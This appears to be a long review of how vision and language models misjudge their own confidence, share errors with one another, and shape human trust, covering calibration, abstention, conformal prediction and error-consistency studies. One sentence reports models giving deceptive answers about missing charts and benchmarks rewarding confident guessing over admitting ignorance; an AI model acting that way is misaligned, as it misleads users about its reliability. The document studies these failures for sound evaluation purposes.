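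On MMBench, GPT-4o's stated confidence had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than its internal confidence (0.06 against 0.08) but was much worse at picking out errors.

Stated confidence is also often far too high. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 in most settings, both for models trained to follow instructions and for those trained to reason in text. It also found that models trained to reason about images did better.

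Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, had two small models choose among four names for the food in each of 100 photographs. The test was repeated with the photographs degraded in ways a phone might degrade them, with compression, blur, glare, tilt and poor light. One of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence between 87% and 90% in every condition. Under strong glare it got 87 of 100 right, and its internal confidence had a ranking score of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for its stated confidence. On clean photographs the scores were 0.92 and 0.49, but the model made only one mistake there, so that comparison means little.

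Stated and internal confidence both failed to warn of errors when the photographs were so dark that a person would have noticed at once. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give, but its stated confidence fell by only three percentage points and its internal confidence by six. The other model's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its internal confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

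Missing evidence can have a similar effect. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 300 questions about short videos, showing it up to 18 frames from each and then only six. Average stated confidence fell from 83% to 80%, and accuracy fell by about four points. Ortiz treats the small drop in confidence as a failure because two-thirds of the frames had gone, but that seems too harsh, since confidence fell nearly as much as accuracy. Showing the model only the first half of each video gave stronger evidence. Its accuracy, measured with a slightly different prompt, fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while its average internal confidence fell by only one point.

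Developers can train a model to state better-calibrated confidence scores, but those scores may still depend little on the image. *VL-Calibration* (2026) addresses the concern that a model's language habits mask its uncertainty about what it sees. It trains the model to give separate scores for seeing and reasoning, which users then combine so that the lower score counts for more. Scores of 2 out of 10 for seeing and 9 for reasoning combine to 3.3, whereas a plain average would be 5.5.

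Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested a model trained this way and the model it was built from. When they replaced each model's written description of the picture with a different one, its stated confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases for the original model and in 82% to 90% for the trained one. This could be reasonable, since the model still had the picture and could have ignored a bad description. But two different answers to the same question can't both deserve high confidence, and when the researchers replaced the answer instead, confidence hardly changed in 58% to 72% of cases for the original model and 78% to 89% for the trained one. Confidence also didn't reliably fall after the model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck".

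### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models seldom express doubt because the tests used to judge them discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

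Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 10 of the 40 right and scores about 70, so it looks better despite giving about 30 false answers. Developers who want a high ranking have a reason to build the second model.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

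$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > t$$

With a target of 50%, each wrong answer costs one point. The guessing model's score drops to 40, while the other still gets 60.

Current models do less well on a benchmark that penalises overconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading language models 200 questions, some of them unanswerable, and scored each stated confidence by its squared distance from the outcome. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and about 0.06 at 25%. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a system that guesses at random and states its true odds of being right.

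The argument about scoring applies to images too, because many image benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that count right answers. It also fits the finding that deceptive answers about missing charts became much rarer when OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. It doesn't explain overconfidence in ordinary image classifiers, which have no way to answer "I don't know".

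Kalai and colleagues' explanation of where errors come from applies less well to images. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. With a photograph, the evidence is in the input and the model only has to use it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proposes a cause specific to images. When the question alone is nearly enough to determine the answer, training barely distinguishes a model that uses the picture from one that ignores it, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. In its tests, at least one of five models could answer 46% of the questions without the picture.

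Better scoring also works only if a model's internal confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. It could teach the model to decline in those cases, but internal confidence was still high on Ferdous's dark photographs.

### Recalibration

The simplest remedy is to correct the confidence figures after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every score by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. With $T = 2$, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities change from 84%, 11% and 4% to about 63%, 23% and 14%. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled pictures the network hasn't trained on. For Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

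Recalibration does not change which label scores highest, so it removes no errors. It makes confidence match accuracy on average, and only for pictures like those used to choose $T$. Ovadia and colleagues found that its benefit shrank as distortions grew. Averaging the probabilities of several separately trained networks worked better, and five networks gave most of the gain.

Recalibration can even make calibration worse. The newer classifiers are too cautious on familiar pictures, so the correction makes them more confident, which is the wrong change when the pictures get worse. For one of these networks, EVA, every correction that Hekler and colleagues tried gave a higher ECE than no correction at the two strongest levels of distortion. Ferdous also found that a correction chosen on clean photographs reduced the ECE on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756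 in severe darkness.

### Declining to answer

A system can also decline to answer, or pass the case to a person, whenever its confidence is below a threshold. This trades the number of cases answered for a lower error rate. Ortiz measured the trade-off with up to 18 frames per video:

| Confidence threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 296 of 300 | 23.6% |
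| 0.71 | 191 of 300 | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 189 of 300 | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 52 of 300 | 1.9% |

Compared with no threshold, a threshold of 0.71 removed about 52 wrong answers and 53 right ones, so the model had correctly answered roughly half of the questions passed to a person. The table has a gap at around 100 answered questions because the model's stated confidence is mostly one of a few round numbers, such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and no threshold would produce that total.

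As with the gun alerts, the best threshold depends on costs. A clinic where a specialist's check costs a tenth as much as an error should set the threshold at 90%, provided answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

A confidence threshold guarantees nothing about new cases, and it lets through every error made with confidence above it. Ortiz's threshold of 0.71 still gave an error rate of about 9% with only six frames per video, because the model answered fewer questions. A threshold of 80% would have been nearly useless for Ferdous's dark photographs, since the average stated confidence was 87% and most answers were wrong. Ferdous recommends checking a picture's quality before giving it to the model.

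Other outside checks can help where a model's confidence doesn't. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used a separate image-and-text network to test whether a picture was relevant to the question. This cut the mirage rates of 14 models, which had ranged from 57% to 75%, to 7.5%. But a model can still give a wrong answer when the picture matches the question.

### Conformal prediction

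Conformal prediction is the only one of these remedies with a mathematical guarantee. The system gives a set of labels instead of one, and the set contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) is a standard guide to the method.

In a simple version, developers take 99 labelled pictures that the network hasn't trained on and record how far the probability of the right label fell short of 1 in each. They sort these shortfalls from smallest to largest and take the 90th. If it is 0.7, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 30% for each new picture. If the probabilities are 84% for dog, 11% for cat and 4% for skier, it lists only "dog". If they are 45%, 35% and 20%, it lists "dog" and "cat".

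The guarantee holds however good or bad the network is. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its shortfall is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the list includes the right label. A poor network produces longer lists, which may be too long to be useful.

However, the 90% is an average over cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a common condition and 100 have a rare one. If the list includes the right diagnosis for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, it meets the guarantee, with 900 correct in all. But 55 of the 100 patients with the rare condition get a list that omits it. *A Gentle Introduction* notes that a guarantee for each case is impossible in general without further assumptions.

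Like a track record, the guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones. A hospital with a new scanner has to collect labelled images from it and repeat the procedure.

*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) adapts the idea to a model's written descriptions. Its method splits a description into separate claims, scores how well the picture supports each one and drops those below a threshold. With a large enough set of labelled claims, developers can choose the threshold so that, with high probability, no more than a chosen share of the remaining claims are invented. This too holds only for claims like those in the labelled set.

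### Ordinary and bizarre errors

Confidence is generally most useful for catching ordinary errors on familiar kinds of picture. When a photograph could show either of two similar breeds, a network can split its probability between them, and a confidence threshold will catch many of the mistakes. But some of the best-known bizarre errors, such as labelling a panda a gibbon and skiers a dog, were made with very high confidence.

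Those two examples exaggerate the contrast, because people made the pictures to fool a network, and a confident mistake makes a better demonstration. None of the studies above sorted errors by how strange people found them and then compared confidence. They do show that familiarity and difficulty matter a great deal. Confidence failed to warn of errors on dark photographs, where anyone could see the cause, and on hard academic questions, where mistakes are to be expected. It worked fairly well as a warning for newer classifiers on ImageNet-A, even though those photographs produce some very odd labels.

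If a confidence threshold does stop a smaller share of bizarre errors than of ordinary ones, people will see fewer errors overall, but more of those they see will be bizarre, as a proportion. Suppose a system makes 95 ordinary errors and 5 bizarre ones, and the threshold stops 80% of the ordinary errors but only 20% of the bizarre ones. That leaves 19 ordinary errors and 4 bizarre ones, so the total falls from 100 to 23 while the bizarre share rises from 5% to about 17%.

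## Whether machines fail where people do, and whether they fail together

The argument from bizarre errors depends on machines failing on different cases than people do. Researchers can test this by showing people and machines the same pictures and comparing which pictures each gets wrong. Comparing two machines this way shows how well one can catch the other's mistakes.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced the usual measure, called error consistency. For each picture it records only whether each observer was right. Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. The measure compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance:

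$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If both observers are 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 81% of pictures and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 94%, then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.67$$

If two observers each make 10 errors on the same 100 pictures, chance predicts that they will err on the same picture once. If they do so 7 times, their error consistency score is about 0.67. A score of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 means that they fall on exactly the same pictures. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that two equally accurate observers would score 0.67 if one copied two-thirds of the other's answers and answered the rest independently.

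Error consistency measures whether machines fail on the same pictures as people, but it ignores which wrong answer each gives. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a boat, the two count as agreeing, so a machine could score well while giving bizarre answers.

### Early results

In the 2020 experiments, ten people saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Some pictures were silhouettes or line drawings, and in others the object had the surface texture of something else. On the pictures with the wrong texture, error consistency between people was 0.33. It was 0.07, barely above chance, between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, a network with a brain-inspired design, matched people's errors no better, but its error consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.71, meaning the two networks failed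 on many of the same pictures.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison with 52 networks, 90 people and 17 sets of altered pictures. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the sets. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, had the highest error consistency with people, at 0.28. ResNet-50 scored 0.21, higher than in 2020 because the mix of pictures was different. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, put error consistency between people on this benchmark at about 0.39.

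More accurate networks didn't always make more humanlike errors. The most accurate network in 2021, Noisy Student, got 83% of the altered pictures right, but its errors scored only 0.17 for similarity to people's. On a few kinds of picture, including sketches and silhouettes, the more accurate networks made more humanlike errors. On sketches, some networks trained on very large datasets made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks.

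### Whether the gap has closed

Blurred and noisy pictures are common on the web, so networks trained on web pictures have already seen many of them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six stranger distortions for *LAION-C*, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. The best of 58 networks matched or beat the best of 19 people. But error consistency between networks and people ranged from 0 to about 0.4, much as it had for older networks, and Li and colleagues concluded that the newer networks succeed by using different strategies from people.

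A low score is weaker evidence for this when the network is much more accurate than the people. Suppose a person gets 75% of pictures right and a network gets 95%, and the person also misreads every picture the network misreads. They agree on 80% of pictures, and the expected agreement is 72.5%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.725}{1 - 0.725} \approx 0.27$$

The person gets wrong every picture that this network gets wrong, yet the network's score is below CLIP's. Klein and colleagues point out that people tend to be closer to each other in accuracy than to networks, which raises the scores between people. When they reanalysed the 2021 data with margins of error, people were still more consistent with each other than networks were with people. Many of the differences between individual networks were too small to establish from the data.

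Vision-language models show a similar gap. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared 20 of them with people answering questions about images. The best models scored about 0.4 for agreement with people, while a person scored 0.51 or 0.63 for agreement with the other participants, depending on how the experiment presented the question. When people saw the picture only briefly, their agreement with each other fell to between 0.37 and 0.39, about the same as the best models' agreement with people. Radiologists normally look at an image for longer than a fifth of a second, so the scores from brief viewing probably understate how far people agree in practice.

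On charts, *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that every model fell far short of the agreement among people on all six tests. On silhouettes, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared each model's answers with the most common answer among ten people and found that agreement did not rise with accuracy. The 2021 study had found that accuracy and human-like errors rose together on silhouettes, but it measured shared errors, not matching answers. The gap between people and machines has narrowed for some kinds of picture, such as sketches, but on most of these tests people's errors are still more like other people's than like machines'.

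Part of the remaining gap between machine and human errors may arise because networks rely on fine patterns that people can't see. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that blurring pictures before a network receives them makes its errors much more like people's. The best filters removed roughly the fine detail that human vision loses in a brief glimpse.

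### Photographs chosen because a network misread them

ImageNet-A tests image classifiers on ordinary, unaltered photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 categories in which errors would be glaring, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They collected photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded any photograph that either version classified correctly, or for which either gave the right label more than 15% confidence. They then picked clear photographs from the rest by hand. They started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs, of which 8,925 passed the filter and 80 reached the final collection of 7,500 photographs across all categories.

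The resulting errors are often very odd. Classifiers labelled different photographs of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. They also tended to label photographs of snow as a shovel, and photographs of a feeder alone as a hummingbird.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with about ten times as many training pictures | 11.4% |
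| DeiT-base, a newer design | 28.2% |
| CLIP, largest version | 77% |
| People (estimate) | about 90% |

ResNet-50's score is low by design, because the photographs were selected from those it got wrong. The other networks' low scores are more informative, because those networks were not used to select the photographs. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% of standard photographs in these categories right. CLIP, whose score OpenAI reported in 2021, closed most of the gap between ResNet-50 and people within about two years of the test's release. However, CLIP may have been trained on very similar pictures, since its training pictures and the test photographs both came from the web.

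### Whether strange errors fade or move

Engineers can often correct a known weakness by retraining the network. Li and colleagues retrained one large network on pictures with their six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on photographs cut into bent vertical lines, and from 25% to 67% on photographs covered with stickers. But retraining ResNet-50 on most of ImageNet-A did not improve its accuracy on the rest, probably because the photographs share no single distortion that a network could learn to handle.

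*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that misidentified objects have also become rarer in AI descriptions of scenes. Older programs made this error much more often in complex scenes than in everyday photographs, and one mistook a doorway for a mirror. Newer models still make some serious mistakes. For example, a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun.

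But new tests keep revealing new weaknesses. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise things that people see by combining scattered cues. On the same 60 items, GPT-5.5 got 18% right, Qwen3.7-Plus got 30%, and two people averaged 67%. Two people are a very small sample. Also, on one of the 12 kinds of task, the best model beat the human average, 88% to 71%.

When a model makes fewer errors, those that remain can also be more concentrated on one wrong answer. *DecoyCount* (2026) tests counting with pictures that contain decoys, which suggest a particular wrong number. The version of one model with 27 billion weights made fewer errors overall than the version with 4 billion, about 81% against 86%, but it gave the decoy's number more often, in 51% of answers against 44%.

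Even so, strange errors may be less common than they used to be. Researchers build these tests by looking for failures, so a new test can be very hard for a model that rarely fails in ordinary use. Even ResNet-50 recognised, or came close to recognising, about 89% of the dragonfly photographs. A newer model will probably make fewer strange errors on familiar kinds of picture, but its predecessor's weak spots may be a poor guide to its own.

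### Two readers who fail together

If a hospital has a second reader check every scan, the errors that get through are mostly those that both readers make. Two independent readers who each err 5% of the time are both wrong in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. Two identical copies of one model are both wrong in 5%, so the second copy adds nothing. For readers with the same error rate $e$, error consistency gives all the cases in between:

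$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \kappa\, e(1 - e)$$

The table applies this to an error rate of 5%, using scores from the 2020 experiments. Those experiments used altered pictures, so the table's results are only illustrations.

| Pair of readers | Error consistency | Both wrong | First reader's errors that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent readers | 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| A person and a network | 0.07 | 0.6% | 88% |
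| Two people | 0.33 | 1.8% | 64% |
| Two networks | 0.71 | 3.6% | 28% |
| Two identical copies | 1 | 5% | 0% |

The difference between human and machine errors helps when a person checks a machine's work, although it counts against machines in the argument from bizarre errors. A person is a better check on a network than another network is, and can be a better check on a network than on another person. This holds only if the person reads the scan independently instead of deferring to the machine. At 0.4, the best score in *HumanVQA*, the person would avoid only 57% of the machine's errors. Making machines fail more like people would make their mistakes easier to anticipate but harder for people to catch.

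Runs of the same vision-language model can give different answers because the model picks its words partly at random, but comparing them may not catch many errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six models three times each on a path-following task whose answer was a sequence of eight colours. Error consistency between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs failed on the same picture, they gave the identical wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, even though a great many sequences were possible. Getting the same answer again from the same model is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

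### Different models with the same mistakes

Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions in text. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

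Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because two good models would both choose the correct answer and both be marked wrong. Neither explanation helps someone who uses one model to check another, because the second model needs to reject plausible wrong answers.

Shared training data seems to be one cause. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2021 by varying the networks' design and training pictures separately. On sketches, ResNet-50 scored 0.74 with a network of a different design trained on the same pictures, but 0.44 with another ResNet-50 trained on pictures in the style of paintings. The difference was larger on line drawings (0.68 against 0.10) but almost disappeared on silhouettes.

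The evidence on vision-language models is less uniform. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared three leading models in pairs. Both models in a pair failed on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. If the two were equally accurate, each shared roughly half its errors with the other. When both failed, a third model judged that they had failed in the same way in 71% to 76% of cases. It had only a few types of failure to choose from, so some of those matches would occur by chance. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, found that errors were highly correlated only between models of the same design, with low correlations between models of different designs.

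Models can also agree because none of them is relying on the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found 11 questions on which three separately trained models gave the same confident wrong answer and largely ignored the image. These 11 cases can't show how common the problem is.

### Using one model to check another

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 800 right. The judge would get 900 right, and its 100 errors include 80 questions the model also got wrong and 20 the model got right. If the two chose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 80 questions, the judge would accept 48 wrong answers and reject 20 right ones, so the model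 would appear to get 828 right instead of 800. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would appear to get about 807 right.

Taking a vote among many models may not help much. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 vision-language models voted on questions about pictures. The vote was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. On some questions, several models from one family made the same error and outvoted the best model's correct answer. On 95% of the questions, at least one of the 17 was right. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but the models clearly don't all fail together, and identifying the right answer is harder than getting at least one model to give it.

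Averaging has the same weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If $n$ equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

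Averaging the forecasts of three AI forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error variance by only about 15% compared with a single forecaster. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is about 53%. These correlations come from text forecasts and may be different for images.

A second model is most useful as a check if its developers trained it on different data, but buyers can't always find out what data a company used. They can still measure how often the two systems fail together by giving both 1,000 cases with known answers and counting how many both get wrong. If each errs on 50, independent systems would share two or three errors. If they share 40, the second system would catch only a fifth of the first system's mistakes.

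## How people's trust changes after they see a machine err

Knowing how often a scan-reading program errs helps patients only if the people who use the program trust it about as much as they should. Psychologists began studying misplaced trust in machines long before computers could read scans. Their experiments suggest that trust depends heavily on which errors people notice, and less on how many errors the machine makes.

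### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. People who overtrust a system rely on it when it is failing, like the crew of a cruise ship that ran aground after its navigation system failed, while those who undertrust it ignore useful help. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's behaviour most when a system is too complicated to understand fully, as any large neural network is.

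A user's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be too high or too low in nearly every case. Suppose a program is right about 99% of clear photographs and 63% of blurred ones, and three-quarters of its photographs are clear, so it is right 90% of the time overall. A user who is 90% confident in every answer trusts the program too little on clear photographs and far too much on blurred ones.

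### Abandoning a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments on people who watch an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, 361 people played university admissions officers and predicted past business students' percentile ranks in their class from information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model also predicted these ranks, using the same information.

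One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results. A second group made its own predictions for 15 students and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

In the group that saw both sets of predictions, the model was more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 23.1 percentiles against their 26.7. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model's predictions and $1.38 by choosing their own. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them.

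Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. It came within five percentiles of the correct answer less than one time in five, which is probably worse than people expect of a model that the instructions had called sophisticated. But participants' own predictions were worse, and seeing those had little effect on their confidence in themselves. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 in the group that saw neither set of predictions and 2.63 in the group that saw both. Participants' confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 in the first group and 2.66 in the second. Those who were equally confident in the model and themselves mostly chose their own predictions.

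In another experiment, people predicted how American states ranked by number of departing air passengers. The model's average error was about half theirs, but people who had seen it perform were still less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 1,036 people. The effect was smaller in both airline experiments than in the admissions experiment. Their test results imply correlations of 0.12 and 0.15 between seeing both sets of predictions and rejecting the model, compared with about 0.38 in the admissions experiment. The model's larger advantage over people may have persuaded some of them to choose it, but the airline experiments also used different participants and smaller bonuses.

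In the last experiment, people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. Those who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it, so pride in their own predictions doesn't fully explain the results.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Those participants hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes. The finding is compatible with the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also had more confidence in the model than in themselves before they saw it perform. People seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors.

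Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found a similar pattern in a simulated control task, in which an automated aid helped people identify faults. The aid's failures affected trust more strongly than its correct advice did. This imbalance can be rational. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right half the time. After one right answer or one wrong answer, the probability that it is a good one becomes

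$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5} \approx 64\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

The right answer raises the probability by 14 percentage points and the wrong one lowers it by 33. The same reasoning applies to human forecasters, but Dietvorst and colleagues' participants failed to apply it to them. In three of the four experiments that tested this, seeing a person's larger mistakes didn't significantly reduce participants' confidence in that person.

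### Errors on easy tasks

The philosopher Paul Humphreys expected people to lose confidence in Roger, who called a cube a hippopotamus, because the mistake was so elementary. Two experiments from 2006 tested whether people react to machines in the same way. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid, which failed only on difficult trials for some of them and on trials that people found easy for others.

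People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often, even on the difficult trials. This made their performance worse. Whether the aid had missed a target or reported one that wasn't there made little difference.

When a person fails at an easy task, that is good evidence that they would fail at a harder one. A student who can't add fractions, for example, probably can't solve equations. The inference is weaker for machines, because what is easy for a person may not be easy for a network. Rathkopf and Heinrichs warned that people wrongly assume machines make humanlike errors, and here that assumption led people to reject good advice.

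The experiments don't show that people should ignore obvious errors. The experimenters decided when the aid would fail, so its failures on easy trials gave no information about how it would do on difficult ones. In a real system, an obvious error may be a sign that the system relies on an irrelevant cue, which could affect difficult cases too. The participants mistakenly stopped trusting the aid in cases where it was still useful, but they had no simple way of knowing which cases those were.

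### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this kind of inference on a larger scale. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such responses across 79 kinds of task.

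For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when they would. The predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The small model also predicted that people who saw a model fail a basic question about colour would often revise their estimate for a hard chemistry question, but that a correct answer to the colour question would seldom affect it.

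The inferences people make about a model's abilities can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly concludes that the first model can do only arithmetic and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. The user wrongly assumes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it 300 questions, 100 each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets the 100 single-variable questions wrong.

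To see whether this happens in practice, they compared eight real models with the predicted beliefs. Let $b$ be the probability a person gives to a correct answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each case scores

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes misplaced confidence in wrong answers count for more. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight. When $\alpha$ was 99, which suits someone who acts only if at least 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

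The evidence for that conclusion is thin. At the strictest setting, all eight scores fell between 0.379 and 0.392, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so their order could be due to chance. The score at that setting depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have expected a success rate of roughly 60% on those questions, whichever model was answering. Seeing one earlier answer therefore gave them little idea of where any model would fail.

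### Believing wrong answers

People who read a language model's answer are only a little better than chance at judging whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from three models, with explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, using a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the models' normal explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which people couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

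On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so this result may exaggerate how much people overtrust them in ordinary use. That selection doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

Longer explanations made people more confident but did not improve their judgment. In a second set of experiments, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". One model's long explanations were typically 115 words, and its short statements nine. People may therefore trust a vision-language model more when it adds convincing anatomical detail to an invented X-ray.

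Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. This was fairly sensible, because when they chose a different answer they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They didn't know enough to improve on its answers, so even well-founded suspicion would have helped them little.

Wrong computer prompts can mislead people reading a scan, even though the evidence is in the image. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) asked people to search mammograms for cancers in a laboratory task, sometimes with prompts marking suspicious areas. Correct prompts reduced the number of missed masses, but wrong prompts led people to miss more masses and raise more false alarms. People also missed more cancers when cancers were rare, as they are in real screening.

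Such results show what happens when a prompt is wrong, but whether prompts help overall depends on how often they are right. Suppose people miss 30% of cancers unaided, 10% with a correct prompt and 50% with a wrong one. If 90% of prompts are correct, they miss

$$0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 14\%$$

which is less than half as many as before, even though wrong prompts do real damage. The Swedish screening trial is consistent with this, since radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. A hospital could still reduce the damage by having a radiologist record an opinion before seeing the prompt, at the cost of some of the time the program was meant to save.

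### Users who cannot check the picture

Many blind and low-vision people use vision-language models to describe their surroundings, read labels and answer questions about photographs. They often can't check the answers by looking. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 such people for two weeks as they used an app built on GPT-4o. Participants recorded 551 uses of the app and asked it 626 follow-up questions.

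The app's initial descriptions scored an average of 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. It did much worse on follow-up questions, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer another 10.8%, so about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. Questions about text and graphics were the hardest, and 34.6% of those answers included made-up information. The mistakes were easy to miss, such as a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg, or the wrong cooking time.

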